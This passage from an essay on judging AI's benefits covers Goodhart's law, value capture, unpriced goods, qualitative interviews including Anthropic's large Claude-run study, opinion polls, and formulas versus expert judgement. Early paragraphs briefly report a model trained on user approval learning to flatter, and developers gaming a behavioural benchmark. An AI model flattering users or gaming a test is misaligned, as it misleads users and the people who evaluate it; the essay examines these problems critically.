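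Defenders of measurement reply that organizations can limit gaming by using several measures, auditing them and changing them often. Several measures help only if they have different faults. Suppose the developer also asks experts to rate the advice, and they dislike flattery as much as users enjoy it:

expert rating = usefulness − (2 × flattery)

The average of approval and the expert rating equals usefulness, so the developer no longer gains by adding flattery. If the second measure were how often users come back, and flattery made them come back more, the developer would still gain by adding flattery. OpenAI made roughly this mistake when it relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it.

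Audits and rotation deal with faults that nobody predicted. An auditor might interview a random sample of users three months later to see whether the advice helped. Rotation means replacing the test before people learn to beat it, as exam boards do when they write new questions each year. ImpactBench, which grades chatbots on their behaviour in simulated conversations, could need both, because a developer might train a model on similar conversations and earn a better grade without treating real users any better. The researchers could make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret, and the trial with real people suggested earlier would serve as an audit.

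These precautions cost money and never remove the problem completely, because experts and users may both reward a confident tone even when a developer can't profit from flattery. But the effect of Goodhart's law is strongest when somebody gains from a good score. The survey behind the $172 billion estimate is less vulnerable to it for now, since no company's pay or permission to operate depends on the result. If governments began to reward AI companies for consumer surplus, the companies would have a reason to make their products harder to give up.

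### When a score replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to be guided by the simplified version. Such a person forgets what the number was for, whereas a developer who games a benchmark may still know its purpose.

Suppose a teacher adopts an AI reading program because she wants her pupils to love books. The program assigns each pupil a level from 1 to 10. The head teacher praises classes with high levels, parents ask about them, and the teacher can watch them rise each week. After a year, she is choosing short passages that raise levels quickly, and by "a good reader" she means a pupil on level 9. Nobody has cheated, and the levels may measure reading skill accurately, but she is no longer trying to get her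 pupils to love books.

One of Nguyen's examples is the step counter, which can turn a wish to be healthy into a wish for more steps. Another is the ranking of American law schools. Before the rankings became popular, applicants had more reason to work out for themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Now many just want the highest-ranked school that will take them. Nguyen compares this to outsourcing. An institution designs a score for thousands of people, so the score has to ignore what is particular to each of them. Anyone who adopts it as a personal goal gives up the chance to fit her values to her own life.

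Surveys and trials could easily miss this kind of harm. The teacher is meeting her goals, so she may report that she is satisfied with her life and finds her work worthwhile. She might also want a lot of money to give up the program. To detect the harm, researchers would have to know what she cared about before, and whether she would still endorse it if reminded.

However, people's initial values can be narrow, and scores can correct them. The teacher who loved books may have given most of her attention to pupils who shared her taste in novels and overlooked a quiet boy who could barely read. A level of 2 beside his name would make him harder to miss. A doctor who cares deeply about the patients in front of her may never notice that an AI system misses far more diagnoses in a minority group, but error rates for each group would show it. National statistics make officials consider millions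 of people they will never meet. Nguyen accepts that large institutions need standardized measures, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people should adopt those measures as their own goals.

A practical test for value capture is whether someone can still say what the score is for and would ignore it when it misleads her. A teacher who sees a boy's reading level and finds him a book he enjoys has learned something from the score. If she gives him whichever passages will move him to level 3 fastest, the score has replaced her own goals for him. Nguyen's examples make value capture credible, but they don't show how common it is, or whether scores narrow people's values more often than they broaden them.

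### What nobody counts

Leaving a good out of a total has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. This can happen even when everyone involved agrees it is important.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. The change came with a rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines (Borunda, 2026, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*). The agency said its estimates of the economic benefits were too uncertain, but it still estimated the costs to industry, at about $22.6 million a year (Health Policy Watch, *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*).

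An EPA spokeswoman told The Republic that not monetizing health effects is different from not considering or valuing them. That is correct in principle, and as Borunda notes, the EPA already assesses some hazardous pollutants without dollar values. But Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer, objects that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs are given in dollars. Uncertainty is also a poor reason for leaving a number out. If a health benefit might be worth anything from $10 million to $100 million a year, an analyst should report that range, because a reader who sees no figure may assume the benefit is zero.

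Income figures can miss some of the harm AI does to people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that work gives people an identity, social ties and a chance to contribute, as well as pay. If AI replaced a bookkeeper and the government paid her full salary, a study of incomes would show no loss, even if she was unhappy about no longer being needed.

With air pollution, the EPA left out something it knew how to estimate. Some critics of measurement make the deeper claim that goods such as dignity, meaning and self-government are better described than scored. Imagine a town council that lets an AI system decide planning applications. Decisions take two days instead of two months, the error rate falls, and residents say they are more satisfied. But nobody on the council can explain a refusal any more, and a resident who disagrees has no one to persuade. Part of self-government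 is being able to argue with the people who rule you. People can be satisfied with an efficient dictator too, so a satisfaction score could not show that the town had lost this.

Scoring can even damage what it measures. Raz pointed out that people are usually indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that refusing to put a price on a partner's company is part of being a companion. Immanuel Kant similarly distinguished between things that have a price and things that have dignity. If Kant was right, a council that calculated each resident's loss of dignity in pounds would have misunderstood what it was supposed to protect.

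The best reply is that crude measures of these goods exist, and that using them is better than leaving the goods unmeasured. The British survey question about how worthwhile people's activities feel gives some indication of meaning. Political scientists ask experts to rate how democratic each country is. The council could count how many applicants received a reason they understood, how many reached an official with the power to change the decision, and how many won on appeal. If the last two numbers fell to zero, residents would have good evidence that they had lost something, without having to put a price on it.

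Crude measures are worth having when they track the good in question and readers can see what they leave out. The appeal figures meet that standard for self-government but the satisfaction score does not, so the council would do better with no number than with a satisfaction score labelled "democratic quality". It could also put a written description in the same table as the numbers. Jenkins and Nericcio's proposed scorecard for AI systems is designed to hold both qualitative and quantitative entries. A description is still easier to ignore than a figure, particularly for an official who has to defend the decision afterwards.

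### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely most heavily on numbers when other people don't trust their judgement. He thought the usual explanation, that officials were imitating the success of the natural sciences, left out the political pressure on them.

One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required the benefits of federal flood control projects, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed their costs. Powerful opponents, including electricity companies, railways and rival government agencies, challenged the Corps's figures. The Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules about what to count and how. Officials could then say that a project had passed a standard test, and that they had not simply favoured a senator's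 home state.

Porter contrasted the Corps with French state engineers in the nineteenth century. The French engineers were at least as good at mathematics and calculated the benefits of canals and railways, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite, so they could use their own discretion without justifying every step. When a parliamentary committee looked for fixed rules to show whether an insurance company was sound, Victorian actuaries similarly insisted that this required the judgement of an experienced professional.

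If Porter is right, people demand numbers partly because they want fairness. A rule that everyone can inspect makes it harder for officials to reward their friends and gives outsiders something definite to challenge. People who have no reason to trust an expert's discretion are often right to want this protection. For example, a farmer whose land the French engineers wanted might have preferred a published rule to the freedom that suited the engineers.

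The same pressure leads officials to choose numbers that are easy to defend over more informative ones. Porter described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Someone still has to choose what to count, and the choice attracts less attention once it is part of a method. The EPA, for example, could change the apparent balance of costs and benefits without disputing that fine particles kill people. Using numbers doesn't guarantee trust either, since the Corps and its rivals went on to argue about how to calculate benefits.

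AI companies are in a similar position to the Corps. They profit from their products, so the public has good reason to doubt their claims that these benefit humanity. A figure such as weekly users or a benchmark score is easier to defend than a company's own opinion, or than an estimate of loneliness or lost skills, which depends on more assumptions. A company under suspicion may therefore prefer to publish the figures least useful for judging whether people's lives have improved.

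## How qualitative assessment works

Qualitative researchers interview people, observe them over long periods, trace how particular events came about and organize deliberation among citizens. These methods are much better at revealing what has changed, and why, than at measuring how much. For example, a teacher who once wanted her pupils to love books, and now wants them to reach level 9, may not report any loss on a survey, but a researcher who interviewed her at length or sat in her classroom for a term might notice it.

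### Interviews and coding

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks a few prepared open questions and follows up on what each person says, whereas a questionnaire gives everyone the same answers to choose from. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual advice for interviewers, which includes asking one question at a time, pressing for detail and avoiding leading questions.

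*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes three hypothetical people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a survey. One has struggled to find a flat. Another is fond of his immigrant colleagues but distinguishes between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating her family's view and has hardly thought about it. Building more homes might change the first person's mind but probably not the third's, and their survey answers don't show this difference. The researchers found a milder version of this in interviews with 571 people in Germany. Supporters of the SPD and FDP parties had fairly similar average scores on immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said about it and 9% of what FDP supporters said.

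After the interviews, researchers code the transcripts, which means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages. Suppose a nurse says that AI now writes her notes, so she goes home on time, but that she no longer remembers her patients' histories. A researcher might label these remarks "less paperwork", "leaves on time" and "remembers less". As the researcher reads more interviews, she groups similar codes into themes, such as loss of skill, then rereads the earlier transcripts to see whether the themes fit. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which explores how people who work in AI think about it, one researcher coded 57 interviews and produced 841 detailed codes and 213 broader ones.

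A few dozen interviews are often enough to discover that an effect exists. If 5% of users have had a certain experience, and everyone who has had it mentions it, then:

chance that at least one of 60 randomly chosen users describes it = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Sixty interviews reveal little about how common an experience is. If three people out of 60 describe it, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Many researchers also don't choose people at random. They may seek out users who gave up on a product, for example, because those people know things that satisfied users don't. This makes rare effects easier to find, but percentages from the sample don't apply to users in general.

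### Observation and case studies

People can't describe a change they haven't noticed, so some researchers watch them instead. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing surgery in American teaching hospitals that used robots. In conventional operations, the surgeon needs a trainee's hands, so the trainee learns by helping. With a robot, the surgeon can do nearly everything from a console, and many trainees had little to do but watch. A few became skilled anyway, by practising long hours on simulators and operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

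A study of patients' recovery could easily have missed this, because experienced surgeons were still doing the operations. AI could have the same effect wherever it takes over the tasks that beginners learn from. But observation is slow and usually covers only a few workplaces. People may also behave differently when someone is watching, although this tends to wear off when the observer stays for a long time.

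In a case study, a researcher tries to establish how one particular outcome came about. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, and cancer patients start treatment two weeks sooner. The hospital also hired two radiologists that month. The researcher works out what she would expect to find under each explanation. If the AI was mainly responsible, the scans it marked as urgent should have sped up much more than the rest. If the radiologists were, all scans should have sped up. She then checks the hospital's records and asks staff what happened. The strength of her evidence depends on how well it separates the two explanations:

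odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the AI was responsible ÷ chance of the evidence if the radiologists were)

Suppose both explanations seem equally likely at first, and she then finds that only the urgent scans sped up. If she would expect this 90% of the time under the first explanation and 10% under the second, the odds become nine to one in favour of the AI. A doctor's remark that the AI "has made a huge difference" would hardly change the odds, because enthusiastic doctors would probably say so either way. Researchers seldom know these probabilities exactly, but the formula shows why one revealing record can be stronger evidence than a dozen testimonials.

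We can't tell from one hospital how often such systems work, but knowing the mechanism helps predict where they will. This system should help where urgent scans wait in a long queue, but not where the delay is in the laboratory. Knowing the mechanism can also help explain a trial's result. For example, participants' remarks about asking relatives for recipes helped explain why people who gave up ChatGPT became less lonely.

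### Signs of careful work

Careful researchers look for people and passages that contradict what they have found so far. For example, 20 teachers might say that AI saves them time and three might say it doesn't. If those three all work in schools that require teachers to check every AI-written worksheet, the researcher can make the finding more useful by specifying when AI saves time. Quoting only the 20 would mislead readers even if every quotation was accurate.

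Researchers also compare what people say with other sources. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals about their work (Anthropic, 2025). Of these, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In the company's records of conversations with Claude, Claude helped with 47% of tasks and did 49% itself. People may like to think they are more in charge than they are. But the two samples contained different people, and some users may rework Claude's answers after the conversation ends, so the records aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

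Finally, careful researchers let others check their coding. Guven and colleagues had two people separately rate how specific each interview answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two gave the same score 53% of the time and were within a point of each other 94% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. The conventional minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667, so Guven and colleagues treated these ratings with caution.

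For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), two analysts separately coded the same three transcripts, agreed on a shared list of codes, divided the other twelve between them and then reviewed each other's work. One of them had helped create an AI system and then interviewed participants about it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have limited how frankly people criticized the system, a bias readers can allow for only if it is disclosed.

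### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic invited people with Claude accounts to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Over one week, it interviewed 80,508 people across 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, calls the project probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

The AI interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether it could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts by each person's main hope, whether AI had delivered on it, what worried them and how they felt about AI overall.

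The largest group, 18.8%, mainly hoped to do better work. Others wanted personal growth or better health (13.7%), help with organizing their lives (13.5%) or more free time (11.1%). About 81% said AI had helped them move towards what they wanted, most often by making them more productive. The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%), while 6.7% raised existential risk.

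Many people began by talking about productivity, but gave other reasons when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia said of AI that "it allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". On a questionnaire, the same person might well have ticked "productivity", and an economist would then have looked for the benefit in the employer's output. If the employer responded to faster work by assigning more of it, output would still rise, but the worker would lose the free time. A freelance programmer in France described something close to this: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place."

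Asking people about their deeper hopes encourages loftier answers. Their replies are good evidence of what they value, but weaker evidence of why they began using AI.

### Benefit and harm in the same person

Anthropic identified five benefits of AI, each paired with a related harm that the same use can cause. Claude recorded how many people discussed each benefit or harm, and whether they had experienced or seen it themselves.

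| Benefit | Mentioned | First-hand | Related harm | Mentioned | First-hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Losing the ability to think for oneself | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Economic opportunity | 28% | 19% | Losing work or income | 18% | 4% |

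In every pair, people who mentioned the benefit were also more likely to mention the harm. For example, an Israeli lawyer who saved time by having AI review contracts feared losing the ability to read them unaided. The link was strongest for emotional support. 16% mentioned the support, 12% mentioned dependence and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have mentioned both (16% of 12%). This is the basis for Anthropic's statement that people who value AI's emotional support are three times as likely to fear depending on it. Even so, most people who valued the support didn't mention dependence.

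Part of the link may arise because some people said more than others. Suppose half the interviews were too short to reach emotional topics, and in the other half people mentioned support and dependence independently, at twice the overall rates. Then 32% × 24%, or nearly 8%, of the longer interviews would include both. That is almost 4% of all interviews, twice what we would expect by chance. Anthropic replies that the interview format would make the link about equally strong in all five pairs, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the chance level. So the format can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. Anthropic could find out how large a part by checking unrelated pairs, such as emotional support and fear of losing work.

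*What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, reports from its appendix that benefit and harm were more strongly correlated among people speaking from experience (0.20 on average) than among those speculating (0.07). The commentary concludes that people discover AI's harms by using it. That is plausible, but heavy users have also had more opportunity to experience both benefit and harm.

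Differences between occupations suggest a mechanism. Among people in skilled trades, 45% had experienced learning benefits and only 4% had seen anyone's thinking deteriorate. Among students, more than half had experienced the benefits, but 16% had noticed a decline, as had 24% of teachers. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and less in schools, where it is more tempting as a shortcut. The teachers' figure is weak support, since a teacher with 100 pupils would be counted after seeing just one of them decline. But the idea is specific enough to test in a trial.

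### Weaknesses of the interviews

Everyone in the study already used Claude. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6% of American adults used Claude in February 2026, while 49% used some chatbot. People who had tried AI and given it up, or who had lost work to it without ever using it, had little chance of being included. The 81% therefore describes people who had found some reason to keep using AI. The standard for being counted in the 81% was also low, because someone could say that AI had once taken a step towards her goal and still be worse off because of AI.

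The interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. The wording may matter more than the order. The interviewer asked directly whether AI had already helped people, but the question about harm was about how AI *could* develop. Anthropic reports that benefits were mostly grounded in experience while harms leaned hypothetical, but the wording of the questions made that result likely. Even so, the table shows that most people who mentioned unreliable answers or illusory time savings had experienced them first-hand. If the interviewer had also asked "Has AI ever set you back?", people might have described many more first-hand harms.

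Anthropic was also studying its own customers, through its own product, and had an interest in favourable answers. Some results are unflattering, and one published quotation comes from a user who lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead. Anthropic released all the transcripts from its earlier pilot with 1,250 professionals, so anyone can recode them. For the larger study, it published only selected quotations, so outsiders can check much less. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* makes a related point, that the interviewer was an AI product of the company running the study.

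Turning interviews into percentages creates another problem, because people don't mention everything they believe. In the interviews, 22% raised concerns about jobs and the economy. In a separate poll of almost 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) showed people a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job losses. The populations differed, but even among North American interviewees, only about 25% raised concerns about jobs and the economy. The interview percentages measure what came to mind, which can be valuable, but they greatly understate how many people would agree with a worry if asked about it.

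Small percentages are also sensitive to coding errors. If 2% of people really expressed a certain fear, and Claude wrongly attributed it to 5% of the others, the published figure would be about 7%. In an earlier Anthropic study of Claude conversations, researchers revised their definitions until Claude and human reviewers agreed more than 80% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to identify common themes, but not to measure rare ones precisely.

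Some evidence suggests that AI can do this kind of work competently. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to either an AI interviewer or a trained but non-expert human. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The answers were about equally specific, although with so few students the true difference could be as large as three-quarters of a point on the five-point scale. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of 100 interview excerpts and found an average alpha of 0.74, above the usual threshold.

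Some researchers object in principle. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries, argues that some kinds of analysis require a person who reflects on how their own position shapes their interpretation. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of these concerns but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use of AI, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. The distinction is useful here. Nobody could have read all 80,508 transcripts closely, so the realistic choice was between AI coding and a much smaller study. But people could have read a random thousand and compared the themes they found with Claude's.

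### Why opinion polls look so different

Claude also rated each person's overall feeling about AI from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more, which Anthropic counted as positive. The results of American polls from 2026 are very different. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that four times as many people think AI does more harm than good as think the reverse. Pew Research Center asked in June whether the spread of AI made people more excited or more concerned. In a February survey for Pew, Gottfried and colleagues asked how AI would affect society, and each person, over the next 20 years.

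| Question | Positive | Balanced | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more good than harm, or more harm than good? | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Does AI make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| How will AI affect society? | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| How will AI affect you personally? | 23% | 27% | 31% |

Other polls have similar results. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expect a negative one. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 10% of Americans call its present effect on society positive and 35% call it negative.

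The interviews and the polls can both be accurate, mainly because they cover different people. If 6% of American adults use Claude and 67% of those feel positive, those positive users make up only 4% of all adults, well under Gallup's 9%. Nationality explains much less of the difference, since about 65% of North American interviewees also felt positive.

The available answers also differ. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and notes that many people choose a middle answer when they can. More than half did so in the Gallup poll. Anthropic's regional chart, by contrast, gives an average of 33% for negative feeling. That figure includes everyone who scored below 5, so it seems to count the neutral score of 4 as negative. A man who loves using AI but worries about his job might get a 5 from Claude but tell Gallup that AI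 does equal amounts of harm and good.

People also answer differently about themselves and about society. In Pew's February survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 points for society but only 8 for the individual. About three in ten adults, or roughly six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity. These views are compatible, since a translator can find AI useful every day and still expect it to ruin her profession.

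Outside the United States, the public is more favourable towards AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumber negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its users, with negative feeling at 36% in Western Europe and 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. A sample that is too positive overall can still show differences between regions if it is too positive by about the same amount in each.

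None of these polls measures AI's net benefit. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, but they may have been reacting to the news as much as to their own experience. Respondents also can't observe what AI will do to jobs in 2040. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, but they could still believe AI does good, just as someone can welcome a new drug and want longer trials. Polls are better evidence of what people fear and whom they trust. In Anthropic's own poll, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

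### Experts and citizens as judges

Interviews and polls collect opinions people already hold, whereas technology assessment gives a group time and evidence to form a considered judgement. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 for this purpose. For each study, its staff gathered evidence and asked a panel of outside experts and affected groups to criticize their work. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office. OTA's reports usually set out several policies and their likely consequences without recommending one.

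In 1983, for example, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research on lie detectors. It found some evidence that they helped in investigations of particular crimes, but very little to justify using them to screen employees. A single verdict on whether lie detectors work would have hidden that difference, and a single verdict on AI tutors or companions could also hide differences between their uses.

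Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Critics had complained that its reports often arrived too late to influence legislation, which would be a more serious problem with products that change as quickly as chatbots.

Experts know more than other people about what a technology does, but they have no special authority on what people should want from it. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology began holding consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens make the assessment. A panel of about 14 people spends two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask. At a public conference of several days, the panel questions experts with conflicting views, then writes a report by itself. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but may not change its conclusions. After the first conference, on gene technology, the Danish parliament left genetically modified animals out of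 a national research programme.

The British campaign group Connected by Data used a similar approach in November 2023, during the week of the government's AI Safety Summit. It brought together 11 members of the public, who heard from experts, discussed what they had learned and wrote recommendations. They called for a global body to govern AI with citizens among its members, a larger role for the public in British decisions about AI, and training for people whose work it would change. Their recommendations were mostly about who should control AI and who should get help, not whether AI was good or bad overall, and a survey question limited to that verdict would not have revealed these priorities.

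As with the panels that set weights, the result depends on which participants and speakers the organizers invite, and 11 people can't represent a country. A larger forum can be more representative. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Afterwards, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Most would also accept human-like chatbots as long as users were informed.

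Meta sells AI products, so it matters who wrote the briefing materials and which critics spoke. Larger forums also give each person less chance to question experts and shape the conclusions. Discussion can't supply missing data, either. A panel can explain why it would accept some job losses in return for better medical care, but it can't work out how many jobs AI will eliminate or how many patients it will save.

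## Combining numbers and judgement in a decision

A health service deciding whether to adopt an AI system may have trial results, interview transcripts and a report from a citizens' panel. Someone has to combine these into a single decision. Psychologists have found that even experts are poor at doing this by reading everything and forming an overall impression, which is how most people would do it.

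### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the forecasts of experts, such as psychiatrists and counsellors, with those of simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job. Each man got one point for every fact in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

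Burgess also compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

| Who made the forecast | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" when they found a man hard to judge, whereas the points produced a forecast for everyone.

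Later studies mostly agree. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, covering 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. By Recht's summary, the formula was clearly more accurate, by about five percentage points or more, in 46% of them. The experts were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%, and the rest were roughly level. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, formulas did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and experts in 10%. Experts often did as well as a formula but seldom did better, and a formula costs far less to run.

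Even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes looked at how well a psychology department in Oregon chose its graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the same students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but equal weights also beat human judges in four other studies that Dawes lists.

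Dawes explains that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

Equal weights do well in these studies, and rival development indices rank most countries similarly, because high scores on one measure don't tend to come with low scores on another. Suppose one formula counts grades twice as heavily as test scores, and another does the reverse. If grades and test scores are unrelated, the two formulas still have a correlation of 0.80, so they will mostly favour the same students. But if students with high grades tend to have low test scores, with a correlation of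 −0.8, the correlation between the formulas falls to zero. When AI does well on one measure, it may well do badly on another, so Dawes's result is a poor reason to use equal weights when judging whether AI is beneficial.

### When people disagree about the outcome

Recht argues that formulas win these contests almost by definition, because everyone has agreed in advance which outcome matters, records show whether it happened, and forecasters are scored on average. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, the best single forecast for the group is 30%, with an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A formula that counts past cases will arrive at about 30% if the future resembles the past.

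An expert can sometimes know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will forecast better than the formula. But Meehl argued that somebody should count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception. For a yes-or-no forecast, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are correct.

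Formulas also need updating, because they become less accurate as the population changes. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. Professionals who defer to formulas too often may also lose their own skill.

Judging whether AI is beneficial differs from forecasting parole outcomes because people disagree about the outcome itself. A parole board can look up whether a man was arrested, but two people might agree that a chatbot raised a town's incomes by 3% and cut time with friends by 5%, and still disagree about whether the town was better off. Meehl himself thought expert judgement was indispensable for open-ended questions.

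Dawes would use formulas more widely than this. A university may want students who will have fulfilling careers, which it can't measure for at least 20 years. It can still be fairly confident that applicants with better grades, test scores and references are more likely to have such careers, and adding up these measures is probably better than relying on an impression. This is sensible where everybody agrees what counts as an improvement on each measure. The formula will treat similar applicants alike, although the university can't check early on whether it chose the right weights.

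A dispute in Denver shows how to separate the two kinds of question. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping someone from shooting back. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three aims but did not choose which bullet to use.

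The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The city council adopted the winning bullet, which was better than the existing one on all three counts. Any weights would have favoured it over the existing bullet, so the weights had little to do with why the city could make the change, though Dawes tells the story as a success for equal weights. The weights mattered more for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet beat outright.

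### Scoring the options

The Denver method is an early example of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), in which a group scores each option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results. Angelis and Phillips recommend MCDA for deciding whether to approve medicines in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA*. They describe how staff of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) used it in 2011 to assess belimumab, the first new drug for lupus in 56 years. Everyone agreed that its benefits were modest, but they disagreed about its safety.

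Five specialists met for a day to compare a high dose, a low dose and a placebo. They chose six benefits and three harms, and converted the data on each into a score from 0 to 100. They then weighted each benefit and harm by how large the difference was between its best and worst results and how much that difference mattered to patients, so each weight applies to that particular difference. For example, the share of patients with serious infections ranged only from 5.2% to 6.8% across the three options, and the group gave that difference a weight of 23 out of 100.

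| | High dose | Low dose | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the group's weights | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| With no weight on possible serious side effects | 46 | 33 | 33 |

The three options in the first row scored almost the same, so small changes in the weights could make any of them win. This explains why the specialists had struggled to agree. The group then considered a criterion called potential serious adverse events, which covered dangers, such as tumours and harm in pregnancy, that had not occurred in the trials. When the group set the weight on this criterion to zero, the high dose led by 13 points, although the paper's text mistakenly gives the lead as six.

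The exercise usefully reduced a vague disagreement about safety to the question of how seriously regulators should take a danger that nobody has yet observed. But setting the weight to zero was the wrong answer. The weight should reflect how bad a tumour would be, and the trial evidence should affect only the estimate of how likely one is. If none of 1,000 patients develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

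Angelis and Phillips report that experts are often happy to deal with poor data by giving a criterion less weight. Applied to AI, this habit would reduce the weight of the harms that are hardest to measure, such as a gradual loss of skill. It would be better to report a range, as with the air pollution estimates.

The EMA's committee recommended the drug three months later, but its members had not seen the model, so the case doesn't show that MCDA changed the decision. One of the paper's two authors also ran the meeting, and there was no comparison group that only talked for a day.

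### A table and a written verdict

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) structures the evidence without adding it up. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out a table with four rows:

- the condition, including how serious it is and whom it affects
- current treatments, and the patients they fail to help
- the drug's benefits
- its risks, and ways to manage them

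For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall verdict without using weights, which the guidance calls an "informed judgment". The same side effect may be acceptable in a drug for an untreatable disease and unacceptable in one that healthy people take to prevent illness, and the first two rows make that context hard to overlook.

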